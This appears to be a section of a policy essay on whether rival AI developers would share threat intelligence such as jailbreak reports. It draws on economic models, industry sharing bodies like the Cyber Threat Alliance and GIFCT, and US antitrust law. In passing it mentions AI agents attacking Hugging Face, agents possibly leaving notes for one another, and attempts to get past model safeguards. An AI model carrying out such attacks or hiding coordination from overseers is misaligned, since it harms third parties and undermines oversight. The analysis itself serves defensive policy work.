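Economists began to model information sharing between companies soon after the first ISACs appeared. In one of their two standard models, companies hold back even though they have nothing to fear from each other. In the other, companies share more when they compete more closely.

### Holding back without competition

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies that each protect one valuable set of data, such as customer records, and choose how much to spend on security. Spending more makes a break-in less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If a company shares some of what it learns, part of its spending also protects the other company, without weakening its own protection.

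Their model leaves out the most obvious effect of competition, which is that a company may gain from a break-in at its rival. They acknowledged that such a gain would be a reason not to share, but they wanted to look for less obvious obstacles.

Sharing saves money in this model. In one example, the two companies would spend 10 and 8 on security if they shared nothing. If the first shares a quarter of what it learns and the second shares half, they spend about 7 and 6, and each is as safe as before. Under other assumptions, sharing can leave the companies safer or less safe, but it always lowers their total costs, including expected losses from break-ins.

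The same saving gives each company a reason to break the agreement. If one company shares more, the other spends less on its own security and so has less to share in return. In Gordon and colleagues' model, when each company could choose how much to share, both shared nothing.

This argument is about security budgets, which a single suspicious internet address would hardly change. It applies better to the Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak repositories, since a developer that receives hundreds of tested jailbreaks might well do less testing of its own.

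Gordon and colleagues suggested charging each member of a sharing body for the other members' losses, minus a fixed subsidy. The charge would make each company care about the others' break-ins as much as its own. If everyone shared fully and spent the right amount, the charges and subsidies would cancel out on average. But the body would have to know how likely a break-in was at each member and how much it would cost. OpenAI seems unlikely to give the Forum that information, or to pay for a break-in at Google.

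### Why closer rivals might share more

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds competition by modeling two companies that sell similar products. The companies first decide how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, then set their prices.

A company that shares information can lose customers if the information leaks. Gal-Or and Ghose give the example of Next Generation Software Services, a security firm that broke off relations with the reporting centre CERT in January 2003. The firm claimed that CERT had passed details of software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors.

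Sharing also makes the rival's product more attractive, because customers have more confidence in a company that learns from others' mistakes. In the model, this benefits the sender, because the rival can charge more and the sender then faces less pressure to keep its own price low. The rival's price matters more to the sender when their products are more alike, so companies with closely competing products gain more from this effect and share more.

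The effect is easier to see in a simplified case. Suppose a leak harms only the company whose secret gets out, and the harm grows with the square of the amount shared. For a given security budget, the equations then reduce to:

fraction shared = (k × d × t) ÷ 4c

Here k measures how closely the products compete, from 0 for two local monopolies to nearly 1 for almost identical products. The sender spends t on security, d is how much customers reward the rival for what it receives, and c is how badly leaks hurt the sender.

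If k is 0, the company shares nothing. A utility with captive customers is close to this case, because it gains nothing when its neighbour can charge more, and even a small risk of a leak is enough to deter it from sharing. The model leaves out the wires that connect utilities, but it offers one explanation for why so few E-ISAC members reported voluntarily.

Whether the result carries over to AI developers depends partly on d. If d is zero or negative, the companies share nothing, however closely they compete. The Forum publishes very little about what its members share, so a customer choosing between Claude and Gemini can hardly reward Google for fixing a jailbreak it heard about from Anthropic. Most customers never try to misuse Gemini, so they probably wouldn't notice that it had become harder to misuse.

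Gal-Or and Ghose found that companies have less reason to share information if it lowers a rival's cost per sale, because the rival may then cut its price. This could easily happen with AI, since developers run automatic filters on users' requests and the cost of filtering rises with the number of requests. If a warning from Anthropic let Google replace a filter with a cheaper one, Google could afford to charge less for Gemini.

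AI developers also compete on how capable their models are. A rival that earns more because customers trust it might spend the money on training a better model, which would hurt the company that shared the intelligence much more than a higher price would help it. The economic model leaves out this competition over capability, so I would not expect its result to hold for frontier developers.

Even in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, two companies acting separately share less information than would maximise their combined profits. That profit-maximising amount is itself less than would be best if customers' interests were also counted.

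### What later models add

According to an abstract by Dengpan Liu, Yonghua Ji and Vijay Mookerjee, which Schneier (2011) reproduced in *Sharing Security Information and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, companies willingly share security information if the data they hold is "complementary" but not if it is "substitutable". These terms describe the data a hacker would steal, not the companies' products, as a summary from UT Dallas (2021) makes clear. Data is complementary if a hacker has to steal from both companies and combine the results, and substitutable if stealing from either one is enough.

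In the substitutable case, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by holding back, whether or not the other shares, although both would be better off if both shared. The weights of frontier models probably fall under this case. A thief who wants a model that is good at hacking needs only one, so if OpenAI helps Google keep the thief out, the thief may try OpenAI next. Something similar happened with distillation when staff at Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable 5 and turned to models they thought had weaker safeguards.

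Some misuse is closer to the complementary case. The studio that ran fake dating profiles used three companies' models for three different jobs, so each company could hinder the operation by helping the others detect it. But the studio could presumably have replaced any of the models with another.

Hausken's *Information sharing among firms and cyber attacks* (2007) found that companies share more when their security is more interdependent, and gave US telecommunications as an example. They still free ride if each looks after only its own interests. *Security Investment, Hacking, and Information Sharing between Firms and between Hackers* (2017) uses a similar model in which interdependence can also be negative, so one company's defences make the other less safe.

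All these results depend on largely untested assumptions. *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (2017), a survey of the field, found that many models assume sharing is beneficial, often without evidence from real companies. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to security, 12 of them on information sharing. They found that the models largely ignore uncertainty and usually assume that the players know one another's aims and options.

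Real developers know much less than that. A developer that finds a jailbreak may not know whether it works on a rival's model, how much harm it could do there, or whether the rival has already fixed it.

### An invented example

The main forces in these models fit into a small example. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose two AI developers each have one report they could send to the other. A report is worth 3 to the company that receives it and costs the sender 1, mostly in staff and lawyers' time. Because the companies compete, the sender also loses business worth a share s of the receiver's gain. If s is 1/3, for instance, the sender loses business worth 1.

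If both companies share, each gains 3 from the other's report, loses 1 by sending its own and loses 3s to competition, for a net payoff of 2 − 3s. Both are better off than if neither had shared, as long as s is below 2/3.

But each company would do better still if it received the other's report and sent nothing, because sending a report leaves a company worse off by 1 + 3s whatever the other company does.

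| Share of the rival's gain that the sender loses (s) | Result for each company if both share | What a company saves by holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 |

The first row roughly describes utilities that don't compete. Sharing benefits them as a group, but each still saves 1 by keeping quiet. Competition strengthens the incentive to keep quiet and reduces what they gain by sharing. Above 2/3, an agreement to share is pointless because it would leave both companies worse off even if both fully honored it.

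The example treats the two companies as equals, but in the jailbreak tests of July 2026, some developers had much stronger safeguards than others. Suppose the stronger company's report is worth 3 to the weaker company, but the weaker company's report is worth only 1 to the stronger. The stronger company gains 1 and loses 1 + 3s, so it is worse off if there is any competition at all. It would need some other reason to take part.

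A report is worth less on average when the attack might not work on the rival's model, but the sender pays its staff and lawyers either way. If the attack has only a one in ten chance of working, as in the tests on payment agents, a report would have to be worth 30 when it was relevant to be worth 3 on average.

### When one company's failure harms the others

The model so far assumes that the sender gains nothing from protecting its rival. If a failure at the rival would also harm the sender, the sender gains a benefit g when its report keeps the rival safe. When g is greater than 1 + 3s, the sender's loss from sending a report, the company will share without any agreement, even with a rival that never sends anything back.

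For utilities that don't compete, g only has to exceed the cost of writing the report, which is 1. It may be far greater for a report of an attack on control systems, because a neighbour's failure can spread along shared wires, and it is close to zero for a report of copper theft at a distant substation. Most E-ISAC members sent no voluntary reports in 2019, so g was probably too small for most of them most of the time, or reporting cost them more than it appears to.

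For AI developers, g can be positive or negative. A scandal helps a company's rivals if it leads customers to distrust that one company, but hurts them if it leads governments to restrict all frontier models. During the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, customers could switch to OpenAI or Google, so a rival might have gained from Anthropic's trouble. (Such gains are already part of s.) But Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 had the same capability, and OpenAI must have wondered whether its own model would be shut down next.

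Rivals can also suffer direct damage. Many developers use Hugging Face, so an attack on it like the one by OpenAI's agents can disrupt rivals' work. Distillation gives developers a common competitor, which also makes g positive. But better defences at one company may lead copiers and thieves to target another, which reduces g and could make it negative.

The largest possible g comes from preventing disasters. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, every developer would probably face severe restrictions, in addition to the harm to its staff and customers. Suppose each developer would lose 20,000 from such a disaster, on the example's scale, and one report reduces the chance of it by one in ten thousand. Then g is 2, which is enough to make sharing worthwhile when s is below 1/3. But developers can't estimate either number well, and a manager can see the drawbacks of sending a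 report much more easily than a tiny change in the chance of a disaster.

So g varies widely between reports. A developer might warn its rivals about people trying to make weapons, but not about an embarrassing jailbreak that produces insults. The Forum's agreement covers severe risks to public safety and national security, where g is likely to be highest.

### Six companies or 1,800

A central body saves a large industry a lot of effort. A group of 1,800 organisations, a little smaller than the E-ISAC's, contains about 1.6 million pairs. No utility could maintain a working relationship with 1,799 others, so without a central body most warnings would go only to companies the sender already knew.

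Six AI developers form only 15 pairs. Each developer would need five contacts, and their security staff could share intelligence in a group chat. In the invented example, a developer might incur the cost of 1 five times if it wrote to each rival separately, but only once if it wrote to a central body. That saving is useful, but it wouldn't change the economics of sharing much. The Forum has to justify itself mainly through other work, such as agreeing legal terms once for everyone or checking and combining reports.

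Group size also affects how much each company gains if everyone shares. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models a group in which each company pays a fixed cost to share and gains a fixed amount from every other company that shares. In a group of six, every company is better off if all share than if none do, provided each report is worth more to each recipient than a fifth of what it costs the sender. In a group of 1,800, the threshold is about 1/1,800 of the sender's cost. But whatever the group's size, each company does better by holding back if it considers only the present round.

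They also point out that information from many companies tends to overlap, so each extra report adds less. One more utility reporting the same suspicious address might add little to what the E-ISAC already knows, but if one of six AI developers stopped reporting, the others could lose their only warning of a new technique.

#### Hiding the sender

A utility that reads an unattributed alert has about 1,800 possible senders to consider, but an AI developer has only five. If two developers truthfully tell each other that they didn't send it, only four possible senders are left.

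The contents of the report, or a few tests of a jailbreak on one another's models, may further narrow down who sent it. Developers would therefore be unwise to send anything through the Forum that they would not want rivals to trace back to them. Withholding the sender's name might still be worthwhile if it kept the sender out of the press, but it would do little to reduce s.

#### Catching free riders

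A small group has an advantage in sharing information when its members deal with one another repeatedly, because a company that withholds its own reports may later stop receiving the others'.

With s at 1/3, the two developers in the earlier example each gain 1 in every round if both keep sharing. A company that secretly holds back gains 3 in that round, but it gains nothing more once the other finds out and stops sharing for good. The threat to stop sharing is believable because the other company also saves money by stopping.

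Whether this is enough to keep both companies sharing depends on how much they value the future. If each company always detects when the other withholds information, sharing is the better choice as long as a company values the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one. That threshold rises to 80% if companies detect withholding only half the time, and to about 95% if they detect it one time in ten. Without competition (s = 0) and with certain detection, the threshold would be one-third.

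A company that expects to exchange warnings every week for years should easily value the next round at 95% of this one. But a developer that expects to pull far ahead of its rivals within a few months, or to run out of money, might care much less about the warnings they would send it next year.

Naghizadeh and Liu show that cooperation can survive even if nobody can check directly what a company is hiding. The members need only enough patience and some imperfect evidence, such as an unreported break-in that later comes to light. They can rely on an outside monitor who publishes its assessments, or on a channel through which they tell one another their suspicions. But the mathematics shows only that cooperation is possible. A group in which everyone expects the others to withhold information can also keep withholding it indefinitely.

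AI developers can get some evidence that a rival is withholding threat intelligence. Suppose a new jailbreak works on five companies' models in October, and they then learn that a sixth company had blocked it in July. The five might reasonably ask why they weren't told. The sixth could answer, perhaps truthfully, that its safeguards had stopped the attack by luck, but that explanation would be harder to believe the third time it was given.

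E-ISAC staff can count each member's reports, but a utility that reads the alerts cannot easily tell which other members never contribute.

Removing names from reports also makes free riders harder to catch. A central body could address this by telling members how many reports each company sent, without saying which ones. In a group of six, this hides the sources only if several companies report in the same period. If Meta sent the only report in March, members could tell from the counts that it came from Meta.

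The threat of exclusion also has the least effect on the companies whose reports the others need most. A developer whose models already resist nearly every known jailbreak might lose very little if it stopped receiving reports, while one with weak safeguards has a lot to lose.

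## What happened when direct competitors set up sharing bodies?

Banks, retailers, security companies and online platforms have each set up a body to exchange threat information with their rivals, and all four were still operating in 2026. The security companies' body, the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA), is the closest parallel to a sharing body for AI developers. Its members give competitors some of the information they sell to customers, and they have to keep contributing to remain members.

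### Banks

Financial companies set up their centre, FS-ISAC, in 1999 in response to Clinton's directive. Banks compete for the same depositors and borrowers, but they also move money between one another all day. Michael Daniel (2018), the CTA's president, told a Senate committee in *Defending Against Cyber Threats* that these connections let an incident spread rapidly from one institution to others. Banks therefore have a reason to warn their rivals, much as utilities do to warn their neighbours.

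Members pay fees based on their size and line of business, according to FS-ISAC. In 2025 a firm in the lowest of seven tiers got four log-ins to the main intelligence service and paid extra for automatic feeds of indicators, while a firm in the top tier got unlimited log-ins with the feeds included. FS-ISAC appears to require only the fee, so a small credit union can read the intelligence without sharing any of its own.

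FS-ISAC members share warnings about attacks, fraud and failures at common suppliers. In 2025, two reports about North Koreans posing as IT workers helped one member identify someone who had applied for 12 of its technical jobs, according to FS-ISAC's annual review. AI developers also face false applicants and could use such reports.

FS-ISAC had more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries in 2025, but it does not seem to publish how many of them contribute. Daniel counted over 7,000 members in 38 countries in 2018, so either the membership has shrunk or the centre now counts it differently. He called FS-ISAC the "gold standard" for such centres, but told the senators that security was much weaker outside the handful of largest banks. Many smaller institutions could not afford good tools or staff, and a bank gains little from a warning if it has nobody to act on it.

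By then, the eight largest US banks had formed the Financial Systemic Analysis & Resilience Center, a separate group inside FS-ISAC, to work more closely with one another and the government on threats to the whole financial system. FS-ISAC had thousands of members, and these banks evidently wanted a smaller group as well. Theirs was about the size of the Frontier Model Forum. Their example suggests that AI developers could belong to a broad AI-ISAC for general warnings and still keep a closed group for the details.

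### Retailers

The retail centre began in 2014, after thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the US chain Target. Retailers buy similar payment systems and face the same thieves, so an attack that works on one chain may well work on its rival a week later. The centre, now called RH-ISAC, also admits hotels, restaurants and casinos. Membership is voluntary, and members pay dues.

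RH-ISAC had 333 core members at the end of 2025, 52 of them new (RH-ISAC, 2026). During the year, 59% of members shared intelligence, for a total of nearly 20,000 shares. RH-ISAC also reported that 96% of members were "engaged", but that looser measure probably includes companies that only joined calls or read alerts. Since 41% of members shared nothing, sharing cannot be a strict condition of membership.

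The two centres probably count different things, so comparing the 59% with the 10% of E-ISAC members that shared voluntarily in 2019 may overstate how much more willing competing retailers are to share than utilities. If the 59% refers to core members, just under 200 companies made nearly 20,000 shares, or about a hundred each, whereas only nine organisations sent the E-ISAC more than ten reports in 2019. Retailers are unlikely to be writing about a hundred full incident reports each, so a share may be as small as one suspicious address posted in a chat channel.

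Voluntary dues also raise the retail sharing rate, because a retailer with little interest in sharing can save the money and stay out. A utility pays for the E-ISAC whether or not it uses it, so signing up costs nothing more, and the membership includes many organisations with little interest in sharing. If the E-ISAC had charged a voluntary fee in 2019 and only 200 members had paid, including all of the roughly 120 that shared, its sharing rate would have been 60% with no more reports.

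The figures are also six years apart, and the E-ISAC has since made some kinds of sharing easier. These differences could explain the whole gap. Still, well over a hundred retailers and hotels, many of them rivals, shared something in 2025, which would be hard to explain if competition alone stopped companies from sharing.

### Security companies

Security companies sell products that depend on good threat intelligence to detect and block attacks. In 2014 most of them guarded that intelligence closely as a competitive advantage, according to *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*, by Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42. That year Palo Alto Networks and three competitors, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec, made a handshake agreement to share some of theirs. The CTA became a non-profit in 2017, when Cisco and Check Point joined as founding members. Daniel told the Senate committee that the industry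 had been losing ground to attackers and that almost every remedy anyone could think of required better sharing.

The CTA is cheap to run. Its revenue in 2024 was $3.07 million, according to ProPublica's *Cyber Threat Alliance Inc*. That is about what the Frontier Model Forum received in its 2025 financial year. The CTA's tax filing lists nearly all of its revenue as contributions, which presumably include membership fees. "Charter" members commit the most money and staff and get a guaranteed board seat in return, according to CTA terms quoted in a forum thread, *How threat intelligence is shared between vendors*.

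#### The minimum contribution

Each member has to supply a minimum amount of intelligence, which the CTA measures in points. Daniel explained the original formula in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017). A member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. It got five points for each "observable", such as an internet address or a malicious file, that the CTA had not seen before. Each piece of context, such as the group probably behind the attack or the industry it targeted, earned another ten.

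| What the member sends | Points each | Number needed for 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| A new address | 5 | 2,000 |
| A new address and the likely attacker | 15 | 667 |
| A new address, the likely attacker and the target industry | 25 | 400 |

A member that added two pieces of context could therefore meet the minimum with a fifth as many addresses. This encourages members to send information that others can use. A recipient can block an address without any context, but somebody at a hospital also wants to know whether the attackers using it target hospitals.

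Daniel expected the formula to become more sophisticated as the CTA learned what its members valued. The CTA has since moved to a weekly minimum, according to SOCRadar, a member. Neil Jenkins, then the CTA's chief analytic officer, wrote that the formula rewards prompt sharing as well as context (Jenkins, in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here’s how we’re doing it*).

The current point values do not seem to be public. One member, the security company Trinity Cyber, says it contributes several thousand indicators a week (Brown, 2026, *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*). Under the 2017 formula, five thousand new indicators, each with one piece of context, would earn 75,000 points, just above the weekly minimum of 70,000.

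Members must contribute the minimum to get full access to what the others share, and a company that stops contributing loses its membership. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance*, the rule exists because large companies in other schemes often supply most of the intelligence while small ones take more than they give, which causes resentment.

When the CTA had 26 members, Daniel told SC Media in *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar* that it had never expelled anyone for free riding or turned down an applicant for failing to meet its criteria. The threat of expulsion may work, but the minimum may also be easy to meet, because security companies collect malicious addresses as part of their ordinary business.

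Points also measure quantity better than value, so a member could earn its 10,000 points with a long list of trivial addresses and keep its best discovery for its own customers. Jenkins acknowledged that members do not share everything.

#### Names stay on the reports

The CTA labels every contribution with the name of the company that sent it, whereas the E-ISAC removes names. The CTA can name senders because the sender is rarely the victim. When Fortinet finds new malware on a customer's network and reports it, the other members learn that Fortinet found it. The CTA discourages members from including details of the victim.

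Named reports also let members see who contributes and whose information is reliable. A company that repeatedly reported harmless addresses as threats would annoy people it meets at CTA events. But a utility would have a reason not to report a break-in if its name were on the report.

Members also share research with each other, usually 24 to 72 hours before publishing it. They shared more than 215 reports through this programme between May 2018 and the time Jenkins wrote. Recipients can protect their customers before the attackers learn they have been noticed, and they agree not to publish first. The company that made the discovery still gets the public credit.

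AI developers could copy this programme fairly easily. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish reports on misuse, and the Frontier Model Forum began by circulating such reports after publication. Sending them three days earlier would burden the sender very little, and three days matter when attackers can replace their accounts within hours.

#### What the CTA has achieved

The CTA's best-known success came in May 2017, when a program called WannaCry spread around the world, locking people's files and demanding payment. Security companies assumed it arrived by email and searched for the messages. A company that found none could not rule out email, because its competitors might have found some. When CTA members compared notes, they learned that none of them had seen such a message, so they began to look for another route. WannaCry was spreading through a flaw in Windows.

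Daniel estimated that this cut 24 to 72 hours from the response. He runs the organisation and is unlikely to have measured the time saved exactly, but the explanation is convincing. Each company had to reveal only that it had found nothing. AI developers could do the same after a suspicious event, for instance by asking whether anyone else's agents had started leaving notes for one another.

The Cyber Threat Alliance grew from 12 members in late 2017 to 31 by January 2021, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Can the Cybersecurity Industry Improve Cooperation to Beat Threats*. It was still admitting companies in November 2026, when it published *Cyber Threat Alliance Welcomes Seceon as Newest Member* (Jarvis, 2026). When Jenkins wrote, members were sharing more than 3.5 million indicators a month.

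This sharing did not stop the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020. Russian spies had hidden malicious code in updates to a widely used program and gone undetected for months. Cybersecurity Law Report took the damage as a sign that the industry needed to cooperate more. But more sharing helps only after somebody has noticed an intrusion, and nobody noticed this one for most of that time.

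Security companies still compete hard. Daniel told SC Media that sharing "just moved competition further up the value chain". No company had ever seen every attack, so a bigger collection of addresses was a poor selling point anyway. Companies now try to win customers by analysing the data better or acting on it faster. In *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (Daniel, 2025), he argues that sharing makes members more competitive, partly because they have to defend their conclusions to experts at other companies. Daniel has a professional interest in making this case, but Palo Alto Networks was still a member in 2026, twelve years after the handshake.

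### Online platforms

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, when governments were pressing them to remove terrorist material faster. GIFCT is funded by its member companies. The four founders compete for users' attention and advertising, but each platform's efforts achieve little without the others, because somebody can upload a video of an attack to Facebook a minute after YouTube removes it.

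Members mainly share hashes, which are short codes that identify a file. When one platform finds a terrorist video, it can compute the video's hash and add it to a shared database. Other platforms check the hashes of new uploads against the database and decide for themselves whether to remove any matches. They never have to send one another the video or say who posted it.

The database contained 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024*. GIFCT also has a procedure for coordinating members' responses to an attack with a significant online side, such as one the attacker livestreams. It activated this procedure seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). The increase may be due to more violence or to the new version of the procedure that GIFCT introduced in 2025. These figures don't measure how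 many members contribute, and GIFCT does not seem to set a minimum.

A record seven companies joined in 2025, including Anthropic and two of YouTube's direct competitors, TikTok and Snap. A frontier AI developer thus already belongs to a sharing body whose board a Google company chaired that year. Joining probably posed little competitive risk to Anthropic, because a report about terrorist propaganda reveals hardly anything about how Claude works.

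Civil liberties groups have long complained that outsiders cannot inspect the database. If one platform wrongly adds news footage, others may remove it too, and the journalist who posted it may never find out why. AI developers that shared lists of suspicious accounts could spread mistakes in the same way.

### What could AI developers copy?

These bodies all keep to a fairly narrow subject. GIFCT's members disagree about much of what people should be allowed to post, but they could agree on terrorist videos. AI developers could likewise start with distillation and attempted theft, where they agree on who the opponents are. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is narrow in a different way, covering only severe threats but including very sensitive subjects, such as dangerous new abilities.

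All four also use a separate organisation with its own staff, so Cisco does not have to send its discoveries to a Fortinet employee. The largest members still have a lot of influence, for example through the CTA's guaranteed board seats. The Frontier Model Forum already has much the same arrangement. Its six members are probably comfortable with it, but a smaller developer might wonder whether a body run by its biggest competitors would treat it fairly.

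The CTA requires members to contribute in order to deter free riding, but this rule would be much harder to copy. Security companies can meet a weekly minimum because new malicious addresses keep appearing. An AI developer might have nothing to report about its own agents for three months, and then have something very serious. A developer could also easily cheat a weekly quota of jailbreaks by having a model write a thousand variations on one attack.

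A better formula would reward results, for example by giving a developer one point for each rival's model that its jailbreak worked on. In a group of six developers, a jailbreak that worked on four of the other five companies' models would earn four points, and variations that the same fix would stop would earn nothing more. But the four companies would have to admit that their safeguards had failed before the sender got any credit. Staff at the sharing body could run the tests themselves and tell each company only its own result, if the developers gave them access to the models.

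Points could also give a developer with very strong safeguards a reason to share the jailbreaks it finds, even though it learns little from its rivals' jailbreaks. Daniel recommends that companies share whatever they can produce better than others, and the CTA handles ten types of information. If points measured different types of information on a common scale, a developer with weak safeguards could get jailbreaks in exchange for information about distillation, which every leading developer wants.

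Even a good formula would let a developer choose what to send. The developer could earn its points with lists of banned accounts and not report a jailbreak that embarrassed it. For rare and serious events, a duty to report each one would work better than a quota, though compliance would be harder to check. The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed such a duty for incidents involving agents.

### When the safeguards are part of the product

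There is a good argument that we can't learn much about AI from any of these bodies, because an AI developer's safeguards and its model's behaviour are part of what it sells. A hospital choosing between Claude and Gemini may well ask which is harder to trick, and a jailbreak report helps answer that question. Banks compete on interest rates and service, and shops on price and range, so sharing a warning about a fraudulent email reveals nothing about what they compete on. Security companies mostly report attacks on their customers, and platforms report what their users upload.

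The CTA's history supports this argument. For its members, the nearest equivalent to a jailbreak is a flaw in their own security products, which attackers can use to get into customers' networks. In 2025 the CTA had a new policy on how members could discuss such flaws in one another's products, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Cyber Information Sharing Leader Discusses Frenemies, AI and Key Law*. By then the CTA had been a non-profit for about eight years, and its members had exchanged a huge number of indicators. Apparently even rivals used to sharing needed separate rules before they could discuss weaknesses in their own products.

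The argument is much weaker for other kinds of threat intelligence.

| What an AI developer might report | Closest example among these rivals | What is different for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| False job applicants | FS-ISAC's reports on North Korean IT workers | Very little |
| Accounts behind distillation or misuse | Attackers' addresses in the CTA | The accounts belonged to the sender's own customers |
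| Jailbreaks | Flaws in CTA members' own products | The sender may have to hand over a working attack on its own model |
| Harmful actions by its own agents | None | The sender caused the harm |
| Dangerous capabilities | None | The report may reveal how far the sender's research has got |

For the first two kinds, AI developers should find sharing easier than security companies did. When Palo Alto Networks gives Fortinet a list of malicious addresses, it gives away something its customers pay for. Anthropic does not sell lists of the accounts that tried to copy Claude, so it would lose no sales by giving one to Google. Sharing the list would reveal something about how Anthropic catches copiers, but CTA members also take that risk whenever they show one another their research.

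GIFCT's method of sharing hashes, which reveal little, would not solve the problem of jailbreaks. Hashes work for videos because people keep uploading copies of the same file, but an attacker can reword a jailbreak in seconds, and the new version would have a different hash.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged jailbreaks despite the commercial risk. A developer can reduce that risk by fixing its own model before warning the others, as software companies often do with ordinary flaws. The report would then describe a weakness that its customers no longer face. But the other developers would stay exposed until then, and fixing a jailbreak can take much longer than the three days for which CTA members hold back a publication.

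## Is it legal for rival developers to share this information?

In the United States, rival AI developers can legally warn each other about most attacks if they keep to technical information and avoid discussing prices, customers and future plans. A 2015 law protects some of this sharing from antitrust suits, but Congress wrote it before jailbreaks and distillation were major concerns. The law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

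### Why antitrust law worries about shared information

The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can break it by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price.

Suppose two developers each charge $10 for the same amount of model use, and either would lose customers if it alone charged $12. If each tells the other that it plans to charge $12 from March, both can raise their prices with much less risk. Sharing release plans can have a similar effect. A developer that knows its rival's next model is six months away has less reason to hurry its own next model or cut the price of its current one.

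US authorities usually judge exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", weighing their overall effect on competition. They worry most about information on prices, costs, output and strategy, and more about present and future plans than about the past. Sharing a suspicious internet address is unlike these exchanges because it reveals nothing about any of those subjects.

A single incident can produce both harmless and risky messages. If Anthropic finds that a reseller's customers are copying Claude, it can send Google the suspicious addresses and a description of the traffic. If Anthropic adds that it will delay its next model until it has a better filter, it reveals a release plan. If the two companies agree to stop selling to the reseller, they may face a claim that they organised a boycott. They would be much safer if each read the warning and decided for itself whether to keep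 selling to the reseller.

### The electricity letter of 2000

The Justice Department first approved an exchange of cybersecurity information in the electricity industry. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body, asked whether the department would object to its plan for energy companies to share security information. The department replied on 2 October 2000 that it did not currently intend to object (Department of Justice, 2000). This kind of reply, called a business review letter, covers only the proposal it reviews.

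EPRI's members planned to exchange good security practices and the weaknesses they found in particular products, including test results and problems with proposed fixes. The makers of those products could also take part. EPRI expected that members might later share real-time information about attacks.

EPRI promised that members would not exchange prices, capacity or future plans. Neither EPRI nor its members would recommend for or against any vendor's product, and each company would make its own purchasing decisions. The department thought these limits should be enough to protect competition. It added that the exchange might help competition if it made security cheaper and customers received some of the savings. But it reserved the right to sue if the programme proved anticompetitive in practice.

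AI developers could make most, but not all, of the same promises. EPRI promised the department that its programme would be open on equal terms to every company directly involved in producing or delivering energy. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so a start-up might complain that its largest competitors receive warnings it can't get. Admitting more companies would weaken that complaint but make leaks more likely.

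The department also relied on a ban on discussing future product innovation. Utilities could easily follow the ban because they were mostly discussing equipment they had bought. But an AI developer that reports a weakness in its own unreleased model is discussing a future product.

### The joint statement of 2014

In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, extended this reasoning to other industries in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. Some companies were hesitating to share because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies responded that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

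The agencies gave the example of an attacker who floods a network with traffic. A company that knows the attacker's internet address can block it, and the address reveals nothing about anyone's prices or business plans. The agencies also warned that companies could still get into legal trouble if they used information sharing as a cover for fixing prices or dividing up markets.

That October, the Justice Department issued its first business review letter since the statement, according to the National Law Review. In the letter, the department said it had decided not to challenge TruSTAR, a platform for sharing cyber intelligence.

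The statement was reassuring, but it gave companies no liability protection or safe harbour, as the law firm Venable pointed out in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014). It also did not reduce their potential liability under privacy laws, according to Braverman's *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014).

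The statement also doesn't stop private antitrust suits, in which customers or competitors can win three times their losses. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that one such suit, in September 2026, accused the four companies of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. That suit is about the pace of development, but it gives lawyers a reason to be careful about any private channel between the companies.

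#### Does the 2014 statement still stand?

The agencies do not appear to have withdrawn the 2014 statement, but they have withdrawn the guidelines it relied on most, their general guidelines of 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The statement took its version of the rule of reason from those guidelines. In December 2024 the agencies decided that the guidelines were no longer reliable, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*.

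When the agencies began consulting on new guidelines in February 2026, the FTC acknowledged that the withdrawal had left industry without guidance in an important area. It invited comments on information and data sharing, among other topics. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

The withdrawal of the guidelines did not change the law, and courts still apply the rule of reason. The law firm Pillsbury still cited the agencies' favourable view of technical cyber threat sharing when discussing the withdrawn guidelines. A developer that shares an attacker's address therefore faces little more legal risk than it did in 2014. But a developer that wants to share other kinds of information, such as a test of an unreleased model, can no longer consult the general guidelines.

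### The 2015 sharing law

Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing law). It allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and the government, despite other laws that might forbid it.

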